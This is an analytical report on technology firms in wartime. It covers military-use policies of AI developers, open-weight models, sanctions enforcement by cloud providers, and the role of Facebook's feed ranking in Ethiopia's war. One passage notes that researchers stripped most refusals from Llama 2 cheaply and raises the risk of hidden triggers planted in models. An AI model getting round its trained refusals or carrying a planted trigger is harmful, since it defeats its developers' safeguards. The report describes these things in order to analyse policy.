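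Amodei agrees that the military should make military decisions. The disagreement is over whether setting a general restriction in advance is a military decision. Michael said it was, because Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. If they did propose that, he was right to object, since nobody should have to call a company while missiles are in the air. Lin read the proposal as an offer to relax the restriction, and it was that too. Either way, Anthropic could not have stopped an officer who went ahead without calling.

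The term "all lawful uses" also restricts the Pentagon less than it appears to, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main limit is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can change it. Congress could settle both disputed uses by law, which would answer the democratic objection to Anthropic's restrictions and Anthropic's complaint that the law has fallen behind.

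A company's right to refuse is easier to defend when the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and xAI had agreed to all lawful uses the day before. In March, though, Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* described Claude as the only commercial AI system approved for classified use. A sole supplier has more leverage, and the military has more reason to want firm guarantees before depending on one. The military could have insisted on them in 2024, before it put Claude on its classified networks.

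### Five developers' rules

Other developers have drawn the line in different places. Their public policies apply to ordinary customers, and governments often negotiate their own terms.

| Developer | Ordinary customers | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No designing or producing weapons | Pentagon terms allow intelligence and cyber work, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
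| OpenAI | No developing, buying or using weapons; national security work needs approval (October 2025 policy) | All lawful purposes for the Pentagon, with the limits described above |
| Google | No specific clause on military use | Individual contracts; in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance |
| Meta (Llama models) | No military, warfare or espionage use | Exception since November 2024 for American agencies and contractors, later extended to some allies |
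| DeepSeek (China) | Early licence banned all military use; the R1 model of January 2025 has no such clause | No separate terms |

Google replaced its pledge with broader promises of human oversight and respect for international law, which give an engineer or a customer much less to cite than a list of prohibited products. Meta's rule is strict as written but exempts the US military, so an Iranian or Russian officer who uses Llama breaks the licence, while an American officer might not.

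### Once the weights are public

Meta and DeepSeek publish the weights of these models, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own computers. The developer then has no account to close, no filter between the user and the model, and no way to recall the file.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but the user can train them away. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, which only a court with jurisdiction over the user can enforce. In November 2024 journalists found that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it.

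DeepSeek's change of licence made little practical difference to armies, because the old clause would not have stopped a foreign military and a Chinese court was unlikely to enforce it against China's own. In 2025 the Chinese state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek.

Open weights appeal to militaries because an army that holds the weights need not worry that a supplier will cut it off, and it can adapt the model without asking permission. It still can't be sure that the developer hasn't planted a hidden trigger in the model, which is one reason American forces might hesitate to use DeepSeek, however permissive the licence.

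### Banning the enemy's accounts

When the operator hosts the model, it can see what users ask and block them. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned, including some that produced Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Anthropic publishes similar reports. It also refuses to serve some companies because of who owns them, which works more like a sanction.

In October 2024, the month Iran and Israel exchanged missile and air strikes, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts it linked to the hacking group CyberAv3ngers. The US government ties the group to Iran's IRGC and blames it for breaking into Israeli-made control equipment at American water utilities in 2023. OpenAI said the users asked for default passwords to industrial devices, help debugging scripts and ways to hide their activity. It concluded that ChatGPT had given them little that public tools did not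 already offer.

The published evidence consists of the requests, which match the group's known targets. They could also have come from a student of industrial security, so the attribution depends on account records and other signals that OpenAI kept private. Outsiders can't check it, and a wrongly banned user would struggle to prove a mistake. Keeping the details private makes it harder for the hackers to avoid detection next time, but they can still open new accounts under false names, or download an open model and ask it the same questions without being monitored.

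## Sanctions that oblige technology companies to cut service

OpenAI chose to ban the accounts it linked to Iranian hackers. When a government sanctions a customer, however, the company must stop serving that customer or risk a penalty. Governments use sanctions to weaken a belligerent or its backers without sending troops, and they leave much of the enforcement to companies that had no say in the decision. Technology companies enforce sanctions with software across millions of accounts, and they often cut off more people than the law requires.

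### From a list to an account

Most American sanctions start with an entry on a list that the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes. On 18 August 2026, OFAC added Tomoko Akane, the president of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Her entry, in OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026), gives her name, country, and date and place of birth. Once OFAC lists someone, American people and companies must freeze any of that person's property they hold and may not supply the person with money, goods or services, including a free email account.

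Cloud companies have to find customers who are on a sanctions list. They compare names, addresses and payment details with the list when someone signs up, and again whenever the list changes. Software scores how similar two names are, and staff look at the near matches. Requiring a closer match stops fewer people who merely have a similar name to someone on the list, but it can miss a Russian name that the customer has spelled differently.

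In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million over 1,339 apparent sanctions violations, most of them involving Russian companies or people in occupied Crimea. Some sales went through resellers who did not tell Microsoft who the final customer was. Microsoft's screening also missed names in Cyrillic and Chinese, as well as unlisted firms with sanctioned owners.

After a confirmed match, the company suspends the account, and a cloud customer can lose access to its own records the same day. OFAC sometimes softens this with a general licence, a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. *General License No. 12* (2026) gave people 30 days to wind down dealings with those OFAC had listed alongside Akane, and required any money owed to those parties to be paid into blocked accounts.

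Other general licences exempt communications. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) allow American companies to provide certain internet connections to Iran, and some free public software even to its government. OFAC's *Archive of Selected Revoked and Expired General Licenses* includes earlier versions of a similar licence for Russia. Another licence, on OFAC's list of current licences, covers telecommunications involving Ansarallah, the movement also known as the Houthis. Ansarallah controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the country's telephone network, so an American company could hardly connect a call to the city without a licence. Companies may still refuse to provide the services these licences permit.

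### Firms that no list names

Under its 50 percent rule, OFAC also blocks companies that are not on its list if listed people or firms together own 50 per cent or more of them, directly or indirectly.

Suppose two listed shareholders own 30 and 25 per cent of a software firm. Together they own 55 per cent, so a cloud provider must cut the firm off. If the second shareholder sells 6 percentage points to an unlisted buyer, their combined share drops to 49 per cent and the rule no longer applies.

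When ownership is indirect, the rule can block a firm in which a listed man has a small economic share but not one in which he has a larger share. If he owns 50 per cent of a holding company that owns 50 per cent of a data firm, his share of the data firm is 25 per cent. The data firm is still blocked, because OFAC treats the holding company as a blocked owner and counts its whole stake. If he instead owned 49 per cent of a holding company that owned all of the data firm, his share would be 49 per cent, but the rule would not block the firm.

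The EU also treats ownership of half or more as a reason to freeze a firm's assets, but it considers control as well. A listed person can control a firm by choosing most of its directors, by holding most of the votes under an agreement with other shareholders, or by using its assets as their own. If the 30 per cent shareholder were the only listed one and could appoint three of the five directors, EU law would probably treat the firm as controlled, while the American rule would not block it. The EU's approach is harder to evade by selling a few shares but much harder to automate, since a register may list a company's owners without showing whose instructions its directors follow.

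The American approach has since moved closer to the European one. In March 2026 OFAC issued guidance on sham transactions. The law firm Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* interprets this guidance as making the rule "a floor, not a ceiling". In 2025 OFAC had already imposed a $216 million penalty on GVA Capital, a venture capital firm that managed money for the listed Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked because listed people owned less than half of it. OFAC rejected that defence because GVA's senior managers had dealt with Kerimov personally and knew that he still had an interest in the investment.

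A cloud provider rarely knows its customers as well as an investment firm does, so the GVA case is less of a threat to it. But large customers have account managers, and what an account manager knows about a customer's real owner may count as the provider's knowledge.

### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the EU added Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, to its sanctions list over the war in Ukraine. Nayara's refinery at Vadinar can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. According to S&P Global, the company owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and about 7 per cent of its filling stations. WorldECR (2025) attributes the listing mainly to the 49.13 per cent stake held by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

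The EU sanctioned Nayara by name, so nobody had to work out who owned it. The United States listed Rosneft that October, but Rosneft's 49.13 percent stake alone was too small to block Nayara under the American rule, which applies to companies that are 50 percent or more owned by blocked parties.

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days of the listing. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not reach its own data or use software it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Microsoft restored the services two days after the suit became public, before the scheduled hearing. It said it was in talks with the EU "towards service continuity", according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

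Nayara said that the court had disposed of the case in its favour and that it could return to court if the problem recurred. But Microsoft had already given Nayara what it wanted, so the judges apparently did not have to decide whether the suspension was lawful.

The sanctions may not have applied. EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU, and other companies only for business they do at least partly there. Microsoft is American, Nayara is Indian, and neither country had sanctioned Nayara. But Microsoft has large European subsidiaries and data centres, and the asset freeze could have applied if one of them supplied part of the service. Microsoft has not published which of its companies or servers supplied the service. Nayara accused it of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Microsoft's quick reversal and its talks with the EU suggest that it was unsure of the law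 when it suspended the account.

Storage and shipping problems seem to have hurt Nayara more than the loss of software. It cut back refining because it lacked storage for its fuel and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The shipowners were also reacting to the EU listing, and Nayara could not bring them back with a single petition in Delhi.

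### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of the United States and Israel, and the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official sanctioned under the order. In May, Molly Quell of the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, 2025).

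Microsoft disputes part of that account. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had never suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It would not explain what it meant by "disconnection", and the court declined to comment, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*.

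Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC had made the decision and could switch its own users on and off, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's hearing *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Martin Wrigley, one of the MPs, replied that Khan would hardly have chosen to stop using his account, and that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction. Milward accepted that Microsoft had followed it.

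Both versions may be largely true. Khan's listing did not block the court, since he does not own it, but it did prohibit American companies from serving him. If the court removed his account, Microsoft could lawfully go on serving everyone else. So the court may have removed the account itself, but only because keeping it would have put its whole email system at risk. Neither side has published the correspondence that would settle the matter.

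Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reported that the court then decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source office suite. Nobody can cancel a licence for open-source software, but the court still needs suppliers for servers, network connections and technical support.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. According to Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, the measures cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and the dollar, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us".

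But the same day OFAC issued a licence for "certain transactions related to telecommunications and enterprise software" involving the court. The specialist blog Mr. Sanctions reproduced it with three other licences in *October 9, 2026* (2026). The Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* found that the licence lets American IT companies go on supplying and maintaining the court's software and has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the licence's title fits its report. The six-month deadline therefore probably applies to other business.

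The licences that OFAC published with its listings of ICC officials in June 2025 covered matters such as medical supplies and bank charges. The new licence suggests that Washington wanted to spare the court's American suppliers, or at least to avoid driving every international body off American software. The court cannot rely on it for long, because OFAC can revoke a general licence at any time.

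Three of the court's judges are suing to overturn their listings, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The Dutch government has also discussed using the EU's blocking statute, which could forbid European companies to comply with the American measures. Its foreign minister has called this the "nuclear option". If the statute were applied and OFAC withdrew the software licence, the European subsidiary of an American cloud company would break American sanctions by serving the court and European law by refusing.

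### Why companies refuse too much

OFAC imposes civil penalties under strict liability, according to JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*. A company can therefore be fined even if it did not know that its customer was blocked. In 2025 the maximum penalty was about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A company that turns away an innocent customer usually faces no comparable penalty.

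A small customer might bring in $500 of profit a year and have a 1 per cent chance of being blocked. At the maximum penalty, the expected cost of one violation is about $3,780, so refusing the customer looks sensible. A company that refuses all such customers turns away 99 innocent people for every blocked one. Real penalties are usually much lower. Microsoft's settlement came to roughly $2,200 per violation, which would reduce the expected cost to $22. Even then, paying a lawyer for a few hours to establish who the customer is would use up the year's profit. Small customers, unlike large ones such as Nayara, can seldom sue.

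Companies complying with sanctions have repeatedly cut off people from sanctioned countries. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people it connected with Iran, including some who lived in Canada, and later apologised. In 2019 GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code, restricted developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea. It then applied to OFAC for its own licence and restored full service to Iran in January 2021. A determined company can restore service, but it took GitHub about eighteen months and the resources of its owner, Microsoft.

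OFAC has widened its communications exemptions partly for this reason. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, it issued a broader licence that covered social media, video calls and the cloud services behind them, and the 2024 regulations made much of it permanent. Companies still have to read the licence and decide that serving Iranian customers is worth the effort. In a war, those customers may need the services to find relatives or learn which districts are under attack, while their government can usually arrange its own services.

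Sanctions on one person can lead organisations to avoid that person's colleagues too. When the United States had sanctioned only Khan, some non-governmental organisations stopped working with the ICC, and the leaders of one would not answer emails from court officials, according to the Associated Press report that Belshaw quotes. The sanctions did not require them to ignore the court's other staff.

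### Leaving Russia

In March 2022, many technology companies cut back in Russia before any law forced them to. Microsoft stopped new sales, Amazon Web Services stopped accepting new customers based in Russia or Belarus, and Cogent, an American company that carries internet traffic between networks, disconnected its Russian customers.

Estimates of how far Western companies in general withdrew from Russia vary with what is counted. A Yale team led by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld counted more than 1,000 companies that had announced they would curtail operations beyond what sanctions required. Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, two business school professors, counted sales of subsidiaries and found that, of 1,404 EU and G7 companies that owned Russian subsidiaries before the invasion, only about 8.5 per cent had sold at least one by late November 2022.

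The two counts measure different things, since a company can stop selling in Russia and still own an office there. Russia also made leaving expensive by requiring companies to get official approval and sell at a steep discount. For a cloud service, Sonnenfeld's measure is closer to what customers experience, although some companies did less than they announced, and most existing cloud customers in Russia kept their accounts.

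Many Russian customers lost service only when the law required it. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to Russian companies, with a transition period that ended in March 2024. American restrictions on similar software and related cloud services took effect in September 2024. B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for companies to leave Russia, argues that those that stay run a growing risk of breaking sanctions, because Russian mobilisation and defence-procurement laws may force them to deal with people under sanctions. The coalition has an interest in that conclusion, but the risk is real for any company whose Russian subsidiary must obey those laws.

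DIESL found that Western companies' withdrawal from Russia also helped concentrate Russian workloads at Yandex and a few other domestic firms. Russian civilians therefore had fewer alternatives when Ukraine bombed the data centres.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Technology companies have begun to write similar rules themselves. Anthropic already barred customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation subject to control from those countries, including firms more than 50 per cent owned by companies based there, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

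Anthropic's ownership rule resembles OFAC's but covers many more firms, because it depends on where the owners have their headquarters, not on whether a government has listed them. If two unlisted Chinese companies own 30 and 25 per cent of a firm in Singapore, OFAC's rule does not block the firm, but Anthropic will not serve it. Anthropic's threshold is "more than 50%", while OFAC's is 50 per cent or more, so an equal joint venture with a Chinese company falls outside Anthropic's ownership test, though Anthropic could still exclude it on grounds of control.

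Anthropic's restriction was new in applying a limit to Chinese-owned firms in other countries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described it as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had moved to block its programming interface there in 2024.

Anthropic's main reason is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. That is a serious concern about a firm with ties to the army, but the rule would also exclude a toy maker's office in Singapore. Anthropic's other stated reason, that the firms could use Claude to improve competing AI models, concerns its own business as well as national security. An excluded firm has no licence to apply for and no listing to challenge in court. Still, Anthropic set out a clear threshold in advance, which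 most customers in these disputes have not had. It also accepted a loss of revenue that an executive told the Financial Times would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rule can't be explained by refusal costing the company little.

### RT and Sputnik

In March 2022 the EU imposed sanctions on two Russian state media outlets, RT and Sputnik. The measure banned every operator in the EU from broadcasting the outlets' content or helping others to do so, whereas an ordinary sanctions listing forbids companies to do business with the listed party. The ban explicitly covered cable, satellite, internet providers and video-sharing platforms.

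The European Commission interpreted the sanctions broadly. In a message that Google passed to Lumen, a public database of removal requests, it said that search engines had to exclude the outlets' sites from their results. It also said that social networks had to remove the outlets' accounts and any posts by private individuals that reproduced the outlets' content.

RT France challenged the ban, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2022. It held that the EU could use its foreign policy powers to respond to a propaganda campaign that supported a war on its borders. It also held that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not have to hear RT France first because the matter was urgent. The judges accepted that the ban limited freedom of expression, but considered it justified because Russia's government controlled the outlets, which had been supporting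 the invasion, and because the ban was temporary and left RT France free to do research and interviews. They also thought that warning labels or bans on particular items would work badly for a round-the-clock news channel.

The last reason is convincing for a television channel but weaker for a social network, which can label or remove a single post. RT France's case was about its own broadcasts, so the judgment does not settle whether the EU may also require the deletion of private individuals' posts. The argument that the ban is temporary has also weakened, because the EU has renewed it repeatedly and added more outlets.

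*Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann et al., 2024) studied the ban's effect using about 776,000 tweets from some 133,000 users, comparing users in countries covered by the ban with users elsewhere, before and after it took effect. Pro-Russian slant fell among people who had previously interacted with the two outlets, most of all among those who had been the most pro-Russian. It returned to its earlier level within two weeks, and there were signs that other pro-Russian accounts had become more active to fill the gap.

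## Ranking systems that spread wartime content: Ethiopia and the Iran war

After the EU's ban, the platform's ranking system largely determined which of the remaining pro-Russian accounts a person saw, because hardly anyone scrolls far enough to see everything. In wartime, accusations and threats can rank higher in a feed because people react strongly to them.

### How a feed ranks posts

In 2021, Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) described a machine learning system with many layers that builds a separate feed for each of more than 2 billion people. The central step is simple arithmetic. For every post a user might see, the system estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

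score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Posts with the highest scores generally go to the top. The probabilities come from data on people's past behavior, but the company chooses the weights, which determine how much a comment counts compared with a like.

In 2018, Facebook changed the weights it used to rank posts in News Feed. Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would give priority to posts that spark conversations between people. Internal documents suggest that Facebook also wanted to stop a decline in likes, comments and reshares that had occurred in late 2017, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

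The Wall Street Journal (2021) published Facebook's early ranking weights. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then multiplied these points according to how the people involved knew each other. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook valued emoji reactions more than likes because they took an extra step, and that some staff worried this would amplify anger. Facebook no longer uses these weights. It lowered the value of the angry emoji in stages and stopped counting it in September 2020. The full system had more than 10,000 variables, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

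An invented example shows how the 2018 weights could affect the ranking of posts. In a town near a front line, one post reports that an aid convoy has arrived. Another names a local teacher and says he is spying for the enemy. The table gives the number of reactions the system predicts for every 1,000 people who see each post.

| | Weight | Convoy report | Post about the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
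| Likes | 1 | 120 | 50 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Substantial comments | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Points | | 470 | 1,150 |

The convoy report draws more reactions in total, 165 against 120, but the accusation scores almost two and a half times as many points because of its comments. The score would be the same even if 20 of the 30 commenters were defending the teacher. With these predictions, the accusation ranks higher whenever a comment counts for more than 2.8 likes.

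Something similar happened to BuzzFeed, a website that built its business on viral posts. Its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly.

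A platform can also lower a post's score without removing the post. Cutting the accusation's points by 60 per cent would leave it with 460, just below the convoy report. But the platform first has to recognise the post as a threat, which requires software that can process the post's language or staff who understand it.

### The professor in Bahir Dar

On 4 November 2020, war broke out between forces aligned with Ethiopia's federal government and those of the northern region of Tigray. It lasted two years and may have killed up to 600,000 civilians, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas where the fighting took place, so people used Facebook to find out what was happening.

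Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the neighbouring Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook users posted his name, photograph and workplace and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party fighting the government. His son Abrham says they also published his home address and falsely accused him of funding Tigrayan militants (Goldberg, 2026, *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*). Commenters called the professor a snake. Some urged others to act quickly, complaining that the posts only gave him a warning, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*.

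Abrham repeatedly reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed his father home from the university and shot him dead outside his house. By then, moderators had removed neither of two posts about him, according to Context's *Courts push back on Meta’s legal strategy*.

### What Facebook's staff knew

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021, the year the company renamed itself Meta. One document from that year rated Ethiopia's risk of violence as "dire" and Facebook's capacity to respond as zero out of three. In another, an employee wrote that the company lacked "human review capacity" for Ethiopia before the country's 2021 elections. Amnesty says Meta could moderate posts in only four of Ethiopia's 85 languages.

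Digital rights groups also warned Meta in June 2020, asking it to stop its ranking system from amplifying incitement and to limit sharing temporarily. Gelila, who worked for an Ethiopian organisation with a special channel for reporting dangerous posts, told Amnesty International that Meta was "extremely slow in reacting". In December 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, recommended an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook to spread hate in Ethiopia. Meta replied that it would "assess the feasibility". By October 2023, Amnesty had found no sign that the work had begun.

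The documents are less clear about ranking. Amnesty highlights a note about "soft actions", Facebook's term for measures that stop short of removal. The note's author wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to apply them broadly and that "We wouldn't launch if there were material trade-offs with MSI". Amnesty concludes that he put engagement, and so profit, before safety. But the note also lists Ethiopia among the places where Facebook would try the measures temporarily. It is therefore good evidence that the company weighed engagement against safety, but weak evidence that it refused to change the ranking in Ethiopia. Gathimba's complaint is nearly the opposite of Amnesty's, that Facebook preferred soft actions to removing posts because it wanted to protect its engagement figures.

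Some of the most harmful content came from the top of Ethiopia's government. In July 2021 the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that people shared more than 8,000 times. He would have reached a large audience under any ranking system.

### The suit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta in Kenya on 14 December 2022. Facebook users had falsely accused Fisseha, an Ethiopian Amnesty employee, of being a TPLF agent. They chose Kenya because a contractor in Nairobi moderated Facebook posts for much of sub-Saharan Africa. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), they want Meta to change its ranking and moderation to stop viral hate, demote incitement to violence and hire enough moderators. They also want a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims.

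Meta asked the court to strike out the case. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that the contractor had stopped moderating for it in March 2023. It also argued that the case was really a contract dispute, which under Facebook's terms of service belongs in California courts.

On 3 April 2025 the High Court of Kenya rejected Meta's application in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The court found that decisions by moderators in Kenya could affect human rights beyond its borders, and that the terms of service did not remove the court's power to hear a case about constitutional rights. The judge sent the case to the chief justice, who must assign at least three judges to hear it.

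The court did not decide whether Facebook contributed to the killing. It relied mainly on the moderators in Nairobi, who had no part in designing the ranking system. The judges who eventually hear the case could find Meta responsible for leaving the posts up without deciding how its ranking system spread them.

Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025) reports that Meta sought permission to appeal straight after the ruling and took the matter to the Court of Appeal. In September 2024, that court had already rejected Meta's attempt to stop two suits by former moderators, as Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Foxglove, a British group that supports the petitioners, reported another hearing in Nairobi in the summer of 2026 in *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, and expected the result within months. The High Court was then due to hear Meta's objections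 to new evidence on 12 November. Almost four years after the petitioners filed the case, no court has heard its substance. Gathimba reports that the truce that ended the war has collapsed.

Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the report's findings but could not say more because of the litigation. It gave its fullest public defence in November 2021, days after Meareg Amare was killed. It said it had been working for more than two years to keep Ethiopians safe and had acted on more than 92,000 posts there for hate speech between May and October, finding about 98 per cent of them before anyone complained. That percentage covers only the posts Meta acted on, so it doesn't show how many it missed, and the posts about Meareg would not have affected it.

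Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions of MSI before launching it and continually updated the formula. In a statement carried by Canal Meio, he said the aim was still to favour posts that "inspire interactions between family and friends".

### Did ranking lead to killing?

UN investigators had examined Facebook's role in Myanmar, where an army campaign that began in August 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, out of the country. The UN's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission did not estimate how much violence the posts had caused and called for an independent examination of the question. Facebook later acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using the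 platform to incite violence. The campaign began before Facebook changed its ranking formula in 2018, so the new weights cannot have helped to start it, though the older ranking also rewarded comments and shares.

Another group of UN-appointed experts was similarly cautious about Ethiopia in October 2023. They found that online hate speech had "stoked community tensions" and also asked for more investigation. Amnesty presents its report as that investigation and says it leaves little room for doubt that Meta contributed to serious abuses. Amnesty has joined the Kenyan case as an interested party, and a petitioner worked for Amnesty. Its evidence that Meta ignored warnings is strong, but its argument against the ranking system relies on documents about Facebook in general, not on records of how the posts about the professor spread.

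To blame ranking for Meareg Amare's death, a court would need evidence that the killers learned about him from the posts, directly or through someone else, and that they would not have done so if Facebook had shown the newest posts first. Comments urging people to act quickly suggest that possible attackers were reading. But the posts may have reached the killers through a page they already followed, a friend's message or a colleague at the university. Meta has not published its records, which could show who saw the posts and whether the ranking system had put the posts in their feeds.

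It is easier to argue that Meta should have acted on the son's reports, because this requires only that removing the posts in October would have made an attack less likely, regardless of how people found them. But some readers could have copied the details by then, so even a prompt removal might not have saved the professor.

Earlier violence in Ethiopia gives mixed evidence about the role of Facebook's ranking system. In October 2019 Jawar Mohammed, an Oromo politician with a huge following, posted that the government was trying to withdraw his police protection. Protests and violence killed 86 people in two days, and the violence stopped soon after he called for calm on Facebook. Posts can evidently move people quickly, but a leader that well known hardly needs a ranking system to reach his followers. After the singer Hachalu Hundesa was murdered in June 2020, calls for revenge spread on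 Facebook, and at least 177 people died in mob violence and a police crackdown. The government shut down the internet on 30 June, the day after the murder, so many of them probably died when hardly anyone could open Facebook.

### What experiments have found

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest randomized experiment on feed ranking, conducted with Meta around the 2020 American election. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months, a randomly chosen half saw posts in chronological order. This group spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts but more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

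Critics later found that Meta had been using emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, so the ranked feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. The participants' friends also kept their normal feeds. The study therefore can't show what would happen if Facebook changed the ranking for everyone.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of about 1,250 Americans during the 2024 campaign. Seeing less hostility made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched nearly 5,000 American users between ranked and chronological feeds for seven weeks in 2023. Turning ranking on made people's views more conservative,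 including on the war in Ukraine. Turning it off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following accounts that the ranked feed had shown them. That may also help explain why Meta's experiment found so little effect.

These studies all took place in the United States, where researchers could recruit thousands of volunteers and safely ask them about politics. In a war, a survey about the enemy can put people at risk, and no ethics committee should let researchers add more ethnic hatred to people's feeds to measure the effect. Tigray was also cut off from the internet for much of the war.

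Killing is also too rare for experiments of this size to measure. If one user in 100,000 joined a lethal attack over three months, a study of 20,000 people would be expected to include 0.2 attackers. Including 50 attackers in each of two groups would take 10 million participants. Even then, a man with a chronological feed might join an attack because his neighbour with a ranked feed told him about a post. Americans' average warmth towards a rival party is very weak evidence about the behaviour of a few armed men in Bahir Dar, so an experiment that finds little or no change in attitudes can't show whether the ranking system contributed to killings there.

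Studies of access to social media come closer to measuring effects on violence, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking. Müller and Schwarz, in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns with many Facebook users when anti-refugee posts were common, and that this link disappeared during local internet outages. But using Facebook less doesn't always reduce hatred. In Bosnia, Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid people to leave Facebook during the week when the country remembers the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups afterward than those who stayed, possibly because they had fewer contacts with those groups offline.

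### Invented footage of the Iran war

The posts about Meareg Amare used only a photograph and a few sentences. By 2026, people could also make realistic videos of battles that never took place. Unless the platform has identified a video of a missile strike as fake and lowers its score, it can score as well as a real one, because the basic formula predicts how people will react to a post, not whether it is true.

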